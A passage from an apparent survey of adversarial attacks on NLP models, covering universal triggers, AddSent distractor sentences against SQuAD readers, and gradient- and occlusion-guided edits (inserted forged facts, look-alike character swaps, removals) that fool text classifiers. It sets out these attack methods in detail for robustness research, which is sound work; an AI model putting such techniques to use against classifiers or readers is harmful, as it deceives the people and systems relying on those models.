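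AddAny runs a new search for every question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single phrase, or trigger, that would mislead a model on any paragraph with a certain type of question. They fixed a wrong answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for the words around it, using strings of about ten words as Jia and Liang had. The search begins with "the" in every open position and runs the model on a batch of examples. It then uses the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would help if it replaced the current one, an idea from *HotFlip* (2017). For a position with word vector $e_i$, a replacement with vector $e'$ should change the loss by about $(e'-e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$, where $L$ measures how far the model is from giving the chosen wrong answer. The search tests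 only the most promising words on the model, then repeats with new batches. It requires white-box access, but the attacker can reuse the finished phrase without querying the model again. On BiDAF, the triggers produced exactly the chosen answer for 44 to 48 percent of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 32 percent of "why" questions.

To find out why the triggers worked, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The success rate rose to 100 percent for "who", "when" and "where", and to 96 percent for "why". The model had evidently learned to favour any span that looked like the right type of answer, and the other words in the question had made the attack less successful. The researchers also built triggers from words that often appear next to answers in SQuAD, such as "because" for "why" questions. The best of these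 did only slightly better than adding the wrong answer alone, so this association doesn't fully explain the triggers either.

Gradients may not be essential for this kind of search. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, attacked a classifier of film reviews by trying random words. This reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91 to 11 percent, while the gradient method reduced it to 9 percent. But one of the random triggers was "pointless sooooo lifeless", and a person might also hesitate to call a favourable review positive if it began with those words. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by banning words that express an opinion.

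Later searches have found readable triggers too. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used one language model to propose additions to maths problems and a cheap second model to test them. One result was "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." They tried three of these additions on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Its error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent when they counted a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer, which gave the model three chances to fail. Taken separately, the additions multiplied the error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0.

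*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) describes the closest recent attack to AddAny. Its target is Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Like AddAny, the attack changes the added words a few at a time and uses only the probabilities to choose among them. It never adds a word that names the subject of the question. A single phrase per dataset, found using ten documents, reversed the model's decision on 43 percent of documents not used in the search. Jev is fast enough that a search of 2,000 queries takes about two minutes, which mostly removes the computational limit that held Jia and Liang to 1,000 questions.

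## How sixteen reading comprehension models did against AddSent

AddSent needs only a model's answers, so Jia and Liang could run it on sixteen published models, compared with four for AddAny. The average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every model lost at least 27 points.

They drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set, since the test set isn't public. With a sample of that size, the standard error of a model's average is at most 1.6 points, far less than a fall of 39. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced BiDAF in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* and reported 80.7 for the ensemble on the whole development set, close to its 80.0 on the sample.

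While designing the attack, Jia and Liang ran only the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They used the other twelve models, eleven neural systems and the 2016 logistic regression, to check whether the attack exploited something peculiar to those four. The twelve averaged about 38 under AddSent, compared with 31.3 for the original four. The attack may work slightly better on the original four, but much of the gap comes from Match-LSTM, which had the lowest AddSent scores of any neural network tested.

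These are the F1 scores of four of the sixteen models:

| Model | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF Ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader Single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |

ReasoNet Ensemble had the highest original score of the sixteen, but four other models beat it under AddSent. Dynamic Chunk Reader scored only 69.3 on the original paragraphs but got 37.8 under AddSent, more than BiDAF Ensemble. Among the fifteen neural systems, the correlation between the original and AddSent scores is only about 0.4.

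The logistic regression also lost more than half of its score, so the weakness isn't peculiar to neural networks. (Its AddOneSent score sometimes appears as 41.8, for instance in the table that Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, printed. That is Match-LSTM Ensemble's score, which stands in the next row, so it is probably a copying error.)

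The sixteen models averaged 46.6 under AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence chosen at random. Their scores fell about three quarters as far as they did under AddSent. The drop is larger under AddSent because it tries several wordings of the same statement and keeps the one that lowers the model's score most.

Ensembles hardly helped against AddSent. Five of the architectures had both a single and an ensemble version, and the ensembles scored 3 points higher on average on the original paragraphs but only half a point higher under AddSent. BiDAF Ensemble combines twelve training runs of the same network with the same settings and returns the answer with the highest total confidence. This corrects a mistake only if few of the runs make it, and the AddSent scores suggest that they all make the mistake of preferring the distractor sentence. The ensembles did clearly better than the single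 models, however, against AddCommon's strings of common words.

### Where the wrong answers came from

Jia and Liang looked at the questions that a model had originally answered exactly right. When one of the four main models got such a question wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. If the extra text had merely confused the models, more of the wrong answers should have come from elsewhere in the paragraph.

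BiDAF's design helps explain why the added sentence misleads it. The network scores the similarity of each paragraph word to each question word. It uses these scores to find the question words most relevant to each paragraph word, and to give more weight to paragraph words that closely match a question word. When Seo and colleagues removed the step that finds the relevant question words, BiDAF's F1 score on the development set fell from 77.3 to 67.7, so the network depends heavily on this kind of matching.

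BiDAF also represents words with GloVe vectors, which AddSent uses to choose replacement names and numbers. AddSent put "Tadakatsu" and "1881" in the distractor sentence because their vectors are close to those of "Tesla" and "1880". A network that starts from such vectors may treat the altered words as near matches. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distractor sentences also caused errors in the logistic regression, which relies on features such as shared words.

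Most wrong answers were about as long as correct ones, but BiDAF sometimes returned a very long span. The longest correct answer in the development set has 29 words. BiDAF Single exceeded that length in 5.0 percent of its failures and BiDAF Ensemble in 1.6 percent.

These long answers arise because BiDAF predicts the start and the end of an answer separately. It gives each word $k$ a probability $p^1_k$ of being the first word of the answer, and each word $l$ a probability $p^2_l$ of being the last. It then returns the span that maximizes

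$$p^1_k\, p^2_l \quad \text{with } k \le l$$

Suppose, for the Tesla question, "Prague" has a start probability of 0.6 and an end probability of 0.3, while "Chicago" has 0.4 and 0.7. The answer "Prague" gets $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, and "Chicago" gets $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$. But the span that starts at "Prague" and ends at "Chicago" gets $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so BiDAF returns it. Prague is in the first sentence of the paragraph and Chicago is in the last, so the answer is nearly 60 words long. It contains the correct word, but its F1 score is about 0.04.

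Match-LSTM (Wang and Jiang, 2016, *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*) also scores starts and ends, but it chooses only among spans of at most 15 words. With the same probabilities, it would compare 0.18 with 0.28 and answer "Chicago", which is shorter but still wrong. Adding this limited search also raised one version's development score on ordinary paragraphs from 71.2 to 72.7.

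Jia and Liang sorted 100 of the BiDAF Ensemble's failures by type of edit. Changed names were the most common, with 75 cases, compared with 33 for antonyms and 17 for numbers or dates (some sentences count more than once). They didn't sort the model's successes in the same way, so the counts can't show which type of edit is most likely to fool a model. Changed names may be the most common only because so many SQuAD questions contain a name.

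### Which questions survived

Models were more likely to withstand the attack when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Among BiDAF Ensemble's successes, 41.5 percent of the questions shared a four-word sequence with the paragraph, compared with 21.0 percent among its failures. Jia and Liang found the same pattern for all four main models and for every sequence length they tried, from two words to seven.

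A model that looks for matching words should behave like this. If the question repeats a phrase from the sentence that answers it, that sentence matches the question very closely. The distractor sentence often matches less closely, because AddSent may have changed a word in the phrase. For example, the question about the quarterback "who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII" shares "in Super Bowl XXXIII" with the paragraph, while the distractor sentence has "in Champ Bowl XXXIV". BiDAF Ensemble still gave the distractor's answer, "Jeff Dean", to that question, so a shared phrase does not guarantee a correct answer.

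*Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rondeau and Hazen, 2018) provides independent evidence for this kind of matching on unaltered paragraphs. Rondeau and Hazen examined the answers of BiDAF, ReasoNet and a later network, FusionNet, each in a single and an ensemble version. All six got the same 5,874 of the 10,570 development questions exactly right, and on 429 questions none of them was even partly right. Rondeau and Hazen then looked for simple features that separate easy questions from hard ones, measuring the separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

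The number of question words within ten words of the correct answer scored 0.70 in a comparison of the questions that all six models got right with those that all six got wrong. It scored 0.60 in a comparison of the questions that all six got right with all the others. In that second comparison, a standard measure of how hard a text is for people to read scored only 0.53. One of the easy questions is about a dense passage on commutative rings, but it repeats the words "addition, subtraction and multiplication are defined" from the passage.

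Rondeau and Hazen concluded that the models first identify the type of answer a question needs, then choose the span of that type with the most question words around it. Asked when the Super Bowl will use Roman numerals again, for example, all the models returned the only date in the passage instead of the correct answer, "Super Bowl LI". The density of question words is far from a perfect predictor, so it can explain only part of the models' behaviour. Still, a distractor sentence fits this strategy closely, because it surrounds a fake answer of the right type with words from the question.

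Models also withstood AddSent more often when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7 percent of BiDAF Ensemble's successes and 11.8 percent of its failures. Jia and Liang's explanation is that AddSent has to change at least one word, which leaves many matching words in a long question, while changing a single important word in a short question may produce a sentence that has almost nothing to do with it.

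In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied AddSent's sentences on a newer network. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", AddSent added "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco." This sentence shares only "was" and "of" with the question, and the attack failed. When they replaced "Bracco" with "Melfi", the attack worked.

The number of matching words isn't all that matters. Mudrakarta and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on each word of the question, using a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty question $x'$ and moves in small steps towards the real question $x$, adding up the effect of each part of the input on the probability $F$ of the model's answer:

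$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A word's value measured how much it contributed to the answer. They applied this method to 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an AddSent sentence and a question that the network had answered correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded on 508 pairs. It failed 63 percent of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the network relied on, and 40 percent of the time otherwise.

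This fits overstability, since an edit is most harmful when it changes a word the model ignores. In a question about whom Kubiak replaced after "Super Bowl XXIV", the network gave little weight to "Super". It then took its answer from an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV". Attacks also tended to work when an important question word was missing from the original paragraph. One question was about the hotel where the Panthers stayed, but the paragraph never uses the word "hotel". Adding the sentence "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel" changed the answer.

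Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest making AddSent stronger by not changing the words that a model relies on. They show this on only a few examples, and some of the new sentences are less clearly valid. One question asks which country Abhisit Vejjajiva was prime minister of, and their sentence calls him "chief minister of the country of Chicago". A reader could take that as a second, conflicting answer.

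The effect of question length may also come from questions whose paragraphs were left unchanged. About 213 of the 1,000 questions seem to have received no distractor sentence, and short questions are probably more common among them because they contain fewer words for the rules to replace. Jia and Liang's definition of a success doesn't exclude these questions, so a model that answered one correctly before the attack automatically succeeds.

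Unaltered questions could account for roughly half of BiDAF Ensemble's correct answers under AddSent. The table in Hu and colleagues shows that it answered 29.6 percent of the questions exactly right, or about 296. Seo and colleagues report that it got 72.6 percent of the whole development set exactly right, and at that rate it would have answered about 155 of the unaltered questions correctly. Only about a quarter of its correct answers would then have stayed correct when a distractor sentence was added. Jia and Liang's explanation of the length effect could still be right, but comparing short and long questions that did receive a distractor would test it better.

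### Sentences chosen against one model, tried on another

AddSent picks the most damaging sentence for each model separately. To see whether a sentence that fools one model also fools others, Jia and Liang gave each of the four main models the sentences chosen against the other three. In this table, each row gives one model's F1 scores, and each column heading names the model that the sentences were meant to fool:

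| Model tested | Match-LSTM Single | Match-LSTM Ensemble | BiDAF Single | BiDAF Ensemble | No model (AddOneSent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM Single | 27.3 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 39.0 |
| Match-LSTM Ensemble | 33.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 41.8 |
| BiDAF Single | 40.3 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| BiDAF Ensemble | 39.1 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 34.2 | 46.9 |

The models averaged about 43 when the added sentences were chosen at random, 36 when they were chosen to fool a different model, and 31 when they were chosen to fool the model being tested. So about 60 percent of the extra drop AddSent gets by choosing the worst wording carries over to a model that wasn't used to choose it. An attacker who couldn't query the target could still lower its score more by choosing sentences with a different model than by choosing them at random.

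AddAny's strings transferred much less well between models than AddSent's sentences did. AddAny can adjust ten words to suit one model, while AddSent only chooses among a few versions of one English sentence, so it has much less room to exploit weaknesses particular to one model. The same wordings also seem, to some extent, to be hardest for different models. Some of them may come closer to answering the question, which would make them harder for any reader.

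### Why Mnemonic Reader may have done better

The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored 46.6 and 46.2 under AddSent, about 6 points more than the next best model. Jia and Liang conjectured that its self-alignment layer was the reason. Mnemonic Reader matches the paragraph against the question, as BiDAF and Match-LSTM do, but it also compares the paragraph's words with one another, which helps it connect words that are far apart. They thought this might help the model find all the evidence for the correct answer, and so make it more confident in that answer than in the fake one.

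They didn't test the conjecture. A direct test would be to train the same network without the layer and run AddSent on both versions. Hu and colleagues removed or replaced several parts of a revised Mnemonic Reader, but never self-alignment, and they measured the effects only on ordinary SQuAD questions. The revised model did much better under AddSent, scoring 58.5. But it also had richer word vectors, a new attention mechanism and a different training method, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of any one part.

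Another feature of the revised model could help against AddSent: it marks words that appear in exactly the same form in the question and the paragraph. This would distinguish "Tesla" from "Tadakatsu" however close their vectors are. If the version that Jia and Liang tested also had this feature, it could account for some of the 6 points.

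## How a text classifier is fooled by inserted, altered and removed phrases

A text classifier receives no question that an attacker could rewrite into a distractor, so the attacker first has to find out which phrases the classifier relies on. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* describes two ways to find them, one using the network's gradients and one using only its outputs, and three kinds of edit that exploit them. Jia and Liang's AddSent succeeds with any wrong answer, but Bin Liang and colleagues set themselves the harder goal of making the classifier assign a wrong class chosen in advance.

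Their main target was the character-level network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the 14 classes of DBpedia. Zhang and colleagues thought a network reading single characters might learn to cope with misspellings on its own. An early version of the Zhang paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), called the DBpedia results first evidence that a machine can understand text without any knowledge of words, phrases or sentences.

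The other target was Kim's word-level network, with three smaller datasets: 10,662 film reviews, 3,775 customer reviews of products such as cameras and music players, and 10,606 short expressions of opinion from the MPQA collection. Kim's versions with pre-trained word vectors correctly classified about 85 percent of the customer reviews and just under 90 percent of the opinions.

### Why the image method garbles text

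How the characters are coded explains most of the damage in strings such as "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400", which Bin Liang's group produced with the fast gradient sign method. The network receives each letter as a column of 70 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1. If every number changes by a small step, the original 1 is still the largest, so the letter stays the same. The letter changes only when the step is big enough for another number to overtake the 1, and it then becomes a completely different letter because the coding has no intermediate ones.

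Spaces change more easily than letters because Zhang and colleagues code a space as 70 zeros. Raising one of those zeros even slightly makes it the largest number and turns the space into a letter. In the garbled sentence, all the original letters are unchanged, but every space has become an a, b, c or e. These letters come early in the alphabet, which suggests that the program that turned the numbers back into text took the first of several tied for largest in each column.

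The group kept only the image method's use of gradient size to find the parts of the input that matter most. In an image experiment from the 2017 version of the paper, changing the 4,000 pixels with the largest gradients (2.66 percent of the input) produced a wrong label, but changing the 40,000 pixels with the smallest gradients did not.

### Finding influential phrases with gradients

The white-box search looks for parts of a text with large gradients and collects them into phrases. For the character-level network, it has four steps:

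1. Compute the gradient of the cost for each training text, and score every character by the largest value in its column, ignoring the sign.
2. Mark the 50 characters with the highest scores as hot.
3. Mark a word as hot if it contains at least three hot characters, and join neighbouring hot words into a phrase.
4. Collect the phrases from all the training texts of a class and count them.

If $x_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the column of character $i$, the score in step 1 is

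$$h_i = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right|$$

The attacker chooses what to insert from the most frequent phrases of a class, called its hot training phrases. To find where to edit a text, the attacker applies the first three steps to it and gets its hot sample phrases. In a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange, for example, the hot sample phrase is "principal stock exchange of Uganda. It was founded". For the word-level network, the attacker skips the characters and looks directly for word vectors with large gradients.

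The hot training phrase with the highest count for the class Building is "historic" (7,279), followed by "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978) and "Register" (3,418). "Register" probably comes from the National Register of Historic Places, which Wikipedia often mentions in articles on old American buildings. A building doesn't have to be historic or appear on a register, so the network has partly learned which buildings get a Wikipedia article.

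The same list contains "is a" and "is", which the stated rule should exclude, because "is" has only two letters and a hot word needs three hot characters. The list may be left over from the 2017 version, which marked 100 characters per text, required only "enough" of them in a phrase, and gave the same count of 7,279 for "historic". Samanta and Mehta (2017) complained about this kind of vagueness in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, when they tried to reproduce the attack.

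### Finding the same phrases by blanking out words

Without access to gradients, an attacker can hide one word at a time and watch the classifier's confidence. This is called occlusion. Bin Liang's group compare it to fuzzing, in which security testers feed a program many malformed inputs to find out which ones make it fail. If $F_c(x)$ is the confidence in class $c$ for a text $x$, and $x^{(i)}$ is the same text with word $i$ blanked out, then the importance of the word is

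$$d_i = F_c(x) - F_c(x^{(i)})$$

Their example is a 70-word description of the television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, which the character-level network assigns to Film with 95.5 percent confidence. Blanking out each word in turn takes 70 queries, and these are some of the results:

| Word blanked out | Confidence in Film (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Edward" (first word) | 98.2 | +2.7 |
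| "&" | 97.8 | +2.3 |
| "British" | 68.6 | −26.9 |
| "television" | 53.3 | −42.2 |
| "Simpson" (last word) | 97.8 | +2.3 |

"Television" and "British" cause the largest falls, so they are the hot sample phrases. Both are in "seven-part British television series", the phrase found earlier from the gradients. The name of the series, from which a reader can tell what the text is about, slightly lowers the network's confidence.

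The attacker replaces a word with as many spaces as it has letters. Deleting the word would shift all the later text to the left, and that alone might change the classifier's confidence. The character-level network encodes a space as zeros, so the spaces remove the word's signal and leave everything else in place. In this example, the confidence falls to 68.6 percent when "British" is replaced with spaces and to 60.5 percent when it is deleted.

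To find hot training phrases, the group applied occlusion to the training texts, kept the most important word from each, and counted these words by class. About 80 percent of the resulting phrases matched those found with gradients. For the customer reviews, the two methods' top-ten lists shared seven words in the positive class (such as "great", "easy" and "excellent") and eight in the negative class (such as "problem", "annoying" and "flaw"). Each method also found useful words that the other missed, such as "disappointed" and "terrible" in the customer reviews for gradients, and "beautiful" and "charming" in the film reviews for occlusion.

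In the lists for positive customer reviews, "not" ranked seventh by gradients and "no" ranked ninth by occlusion. Both methods seem to measure how much a word affects the prediction but not in which direction, so a word can make the positive list because it counts against a positive verdict. Inserting "not" would therefore be a poor way to make a bad review look good. Bin Liang's group suggest replacing the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which separates the words that support a prediction from those that count against it.

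Occlusion would also need 28 million queries if the 560,000 DBpedia training texts averaged 50 words each. An attacker could run that many on their own computer, but the owner of an online service would probably notice them.

Scoring words by leaving them out is still common. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used it to choose which words to replace in an automated synonym search. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses it to explain the decisions of six classifiers through their prediction interfaces alone.

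### Inserting a word, a fact or a forged fact

The simplest insertion is a single hot training phrase of the target class. Bin Liang's group added "historic" to the start of the description of the Uganda Securities Exchange, so that it read "the historic principal stock exchange of Uganda". The network's classification changed from Company (99.7 percent confidence) to Building (88.6 percent).

The position of the word matters. In the 2017 version, the group reports that when they put "historic" further down, before "exchange had just one listing", the network still classified the text as Company with 99.6 percent confidence. They therefore insert new material next to a hot sample phrase. They don't explain why this works, but the network's design makes such an effect possible. Its last layer of filters has separate outputs for 34 positions along the text, and the layers after it can weight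 each position differently. Kim's network keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so position should matter much less there.

Inserting one word often isn't enough to fool the classifier, and inserting several loose words would spoil the text. The researchers therefore wrapped several hot phrases in a clause or sentence that fits its surroundings. They borrowed the idea from natural language watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a text through small wording changes, such as a synonym, a typo or a phrase that adds no meaning.

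Sometimes inserting a true fact is enough to fool the classifier. One DBpedia text describes *Hot Issue*, a record by the South Korean band Big Bang, released under YG Entertainment. The researchers searched the web for the company's name together with hot phrases from the class Company, and found a suitable fact on Wikipedia. They inserted "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea" after the company's name, which added three hot phrases: "entertainment", "company" and "founded". The network's classification changed from Album (99.9 percent) to Company (94.0 percent).

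This works much like a distractor sentence in reading comprehension. The added words are about the record company, but the network treats them as evidence about the record. A person can tell from the grammar that they describe the company.

When no suitable fact exists, the group invents a "forged fact". They adapt it from real things to make it believable, and reject it if a web search could disprove it. To a description of a light aircraft, the APM 20 Lionceau, they added "Lionceau has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe." The classifier's answer changed from Means of Transportation (99.9 percent) to Film (90.2 percent). In the 2017 version, the inserted sentence instead mentioned an action movie directed by Ron Howard, and the confidence in Film was 82.4 percent. The wording of a forged fact makes some difference, so an attacker can improve the result by trying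 several.

The Lionceau is still an aircraft after someone adds a forged fact about a film to the text, so the original class is still correct. But the text now contains a false statement about a real thing, which would probably matter to the publisher of a test dataset, though it may not matter to a spammer.

### Altering a phrase

An alteration should raise the loss for the present class and lower the loss for the target class. Bin Liang's group take their candidates from a published collection of common misspellings and from pairs of characters that look alike, such as the letter l and the digit 1. A reader can easily miss a swap between look-alike characters, but to the network l and 1 are as different as l and z. The attacker checks each candidate against the loss gradients for both classes.

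In a description of *Maisie*, a 1939 film, the hot sample phrase is "comedy film property". Replacing "film" with the common misspelling "flim" changed the classification from Film (99.6 percent confidence) to Company (99.0 percent). Zhang and colleagues had hoped the network would learn to handle typos of this kind.

The gradients predict the direction of this change but not its size. Swapping the i and the l changes two input numbers from 1 to 0 and two from 0 to 1. Multiplying each change by its published gradient and adding the results gives a rise of 0.07 in the loss for Film and a fall of 17.5 in the loss for Company. Both directions are right, but if the loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the confidence, the loss for Film actually rose by at least 4.6, because its confidence fell from 99.6 percent to 1 percent or less. The estimate is poor because gradients describe only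 the effect of small changes to the input, and replacing a letter is a large one.

The published gradients also suggest that Company was an easy target. For all four numbers, the gradient for Company is about 240 times as large as the gradient for Film and has the opposite sign. This happens when two classes share nearly all the confidence, here 99.6 percent for Film and 0.4 percent for Company. Company was therefore probably the network's second-ranked class for the original text, and the same typo might not have changed the classification to a class such as Plant.

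### Removing a word and combining the edits

Removing a hot phrase lowers the confidence in the current class, but it can easily damage the meaning. Bin Liang's group therefore removes only words that play a supporting role, such as inessential adjectives or adverbs. In the description of *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, "television" contributes most to the network's prediction but is essential to the meaning, so the group removed "British" instead. The confidence in Film fell from 95.5 to 60.5 percent, but the class stayed the same.

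Removal can still help when other edits accompany it. One text describes the Old Harbor Reservation Parkways, three historic roads in Boston, and the network assigns it to Building with 83.7 percent confidence. The group made three edits:

| Edit | Fall in confidence when made alone (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove a hot phrase, apparently "historic" | 27.3 |
| Insert "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here." | 17.5 |
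| Change "Castle" to "Cast1e", with a digit 1 | 10.1 |

None of the three edits changed the class alone. Together they changed it to Means of Transportation, with 95.7 percent confidence.

The combined effect is larger than the separate effects added together. The three falls add up to 54.9 points, which would leave Building with 28.8 percent, but it had at most 4.3 percent. This is because confidence depends on the gap between the classes' scores, and narrowing that gap by a given amount changes confidence much more when two classes are nearly level than when one is far ahead. An edit that seems weak when the attacker tests it alone may therefore be the one that changes the predicted class when added to others.

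### The same edits on reviews and opinions

For the word-level network, Bin Liang's group give one example of each of four edits:

| Text | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | Insert "boring" | Positive, 97.8% | Negative, 90.2% |
| Review of a music player | Insert a clause with "awesome" and "amazing" | Negative, 99.7% | Positive, 87.3% |
| Customer review | Replace "different from" with "not" | Positive, 83.9% | Negative, 92.0% |
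| Opinion | Remove a phrase containing "promotion" | Objective, 87.8% | Subjective, 69.3% |

The film review calls *Spider-Man* better than any blockbuster "we had to endure last summer", which the edit changes to "last boring summer". "Boring" criticizes the summer, not the film, and if anything makes the praise stronger. In the customer review, the edit puts "not" in a remark about songs whose composer "is not the artist", which has nothing to do with the product's quality. Both results fit the design of Kim's network, which lets one strong phrase outweigh a lot of milder evidence.

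The clause in the music player review, "who might think the design is awesome and amazing", describes casual listeners. It attributes the praise to them, and the reviewer's own complaints remain in the text.

The last example is harder to interpret, because the labels may be wrong. According to Kim, the MPQA task is to detect the polarity of an opinion, which normally means whether it is positive or negative. The word "promotion" suggests a favourable text more naturally than an objective one. If the labels really mean positive and negative, the network's new answer looks less like an error, because the edit removed a favourable phrase about world security from a list that also mentions crises, conflicts and rearmament. The text is also unusually long for the dataset, whose entries average three words.

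### The evaluation on 26 texts

To find out whether they could reach any class they wanted, Bin Liang's group picked one DBpedia text at random from Means of Transportation and moved it into each of the other 13 classes. They then picked one text from each of those 13 classes and moved it into some other class. All 26 altered texts that they report fooled the network. Before the edits, its average confidence in the right class was 98.1 percent. These are the averages afterwards:

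| | Phrases inserted | Phrases altered | Phrases removed | Confidence in the target class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text into 13 classes | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 80.3 |
| 13 texts, one target each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 89.0 |
| All 26 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 84.7 |

Moving one text into every class took more than twice as many edits per version as moving each of the other texts into a single class. The 2017 version of the paper describes the choice of those single targets as arbitrary, but for one of the 13 texts, the *Maisie* description, the target was Company, which the network probably already ranked second. The first row is therefore the better guide to how much editing an attacker must do to reach a particular class.

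The amount of editing varied widely. Four texts needed only one edit, and one of these was a removal, so removal alone is sometimes enough. The most heavily edited version had five inserted phrases, three alterations and one removal, and still reached only 68.2 percent confidence in its target. Insertion did most of the work, since 24 of the 26 versions used it. (The table counts hot phrases and not passages, so the sentence about the Lionceau's film career counts as four insertions.)

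At least five of the 26 texts appear to be the group's own worked examples, because their confidence scores match: the Uganda exchange, *Hot Issue*, *Maisie*, and the 2017 versions of the Lionceau and the Boston roads. The examples and the evaluation are therefore largely the same evidence.

The published paper also reports the same results as the 2017 version, which covered only the gradient method and the character-level network, so its evaluation doesn't test occlusion or the word-level network. The group say occlusion could have found every hot phrase in their examples, and the 80 percent overlap makes it plausible that black-box attacks would work about as well. But they didn't test this by crafting a separate set of texts and counting the results.

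Finding the DBpedia phrases took 116 hours on a desktop computer with gradients and 107 hours with occlusion, or about eight hours per class. The review and opinion datasets took a few minutes each. An attacker has to find the phrases only once. Crafting one altered text then took about 15 minutes.

### What the evaluation leaves out

Bin Liang's group don't report a success rate over a test set. Their 26 texts show that a patient person can move at least 14 original descriptions into a chosen class, but not how often this works, because the group don't say whether they gave up on any text or how many edits they tried before one succeeded. At 15 minutes each, editing all 70,000 test texts would take 17,500 hours. Even 1,000 texts, the number Jia and Liang used and Jin and colleagues later used for each dataset, would take 250 hours.

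*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) mistakenly lists 84.7 percent as this attack's success rate on DBpedia, in a table that also gives 99.01 percent for another method. The 84.7 percent is the classifier's average confidence in the target class. The attack succeeded on all 26 reported texts, but its success rate on a larger sample is unknown.

The black-box version also needs the training texts and the classifier's confidence, and the spammer Lowd and Meek imagined has neither. In the *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* example, blanking out "British" lowered the confidence by 26.9 points, but Film was still the predicted class by a wide margin, so a spammer who saw only the class would have learned nothing. Bin Liang's group suggest that such an attacker could train a substitute network and hope that texts that fool it also fool the real classifier, but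 they didn't try this.

### How much of the attack follows rules

A computer can find the hot phrases using a fixed calculation with a few thresholds. It can also list misspellings and look-alike characters and check them against the gradients. A person does nearly everything else. They have to choose a phrase from the list, then either search the web for a fact that contains it or invent one that nobody can disprove. They also have to decide that "British" can be removed from a text but "television" can't. Bin Liang's group acknowledges this human effort and leaves automation to future work.

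In AddSent, rules generate the sentence and people correct it. The attack on classifiers nearly reverses these roles, with a program supplying the material and a person writing the text, who can keep trying until the class changes. The person's judgment probably accounts for much of the quality of the edits and helps explain why 23 students classified the altered texts about as accurately as the originals. It also makes the attack hard to repeat, since another person would write different sentences.

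The attack may owe much of its success to the human writer. In 2017, Samanta and Mehta programmed a version from the description, warning that it might not be exact. It turned only 0.64 percent of a set of film reviews into adversarial examples and lowered a classifier's accuracy from 74.53 to 74.13 percent. Most of the edits in their printed samples are misspellings, such as "intersting" and "winer", and none adds a fact. Their own method, which chose among synonyms, typos and words typical of a film genre, altered 90.64 percent of the reviews and reduced accuracy to 32.55 percent. The comparison isn't a fair test of the original attack, which used other data and a human writer, but it suggests that typos alone have little effect.

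Inserting longer phrases took longer to automate. Bin Liang's group had written theirs by hand, as Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) noted in *AdvExpander*. Their own method uses grammar rules to find places where a sentence can take an extra modifier, and a neural network to propose modifiers until one changes the classifier's answer. For example, "most people" might become "most people whom I interviewed". This reduced the accuracy of all the target models tested, including Kim's network, to below chance. The modifiers come from a general model of English rather than a list of hot phrases, so the attacker doesn't need the classifier's training texts.

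*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automatic attacks in which a language model writes natural-looking edits. It tests them against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, used as classifiers in four tasks. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests an automatic attack on four datasets and eight models. With a single query per text, the attack succeeded at most 50.81 percent of the time.

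## Whether the edits keep the meaning for human readers

Success rates like these count only the model's mistakes. If an edit would also change a human reader's answer, the model's new answer may be correct, and the example is not evidence of a weakness.

### What an edit can preserve

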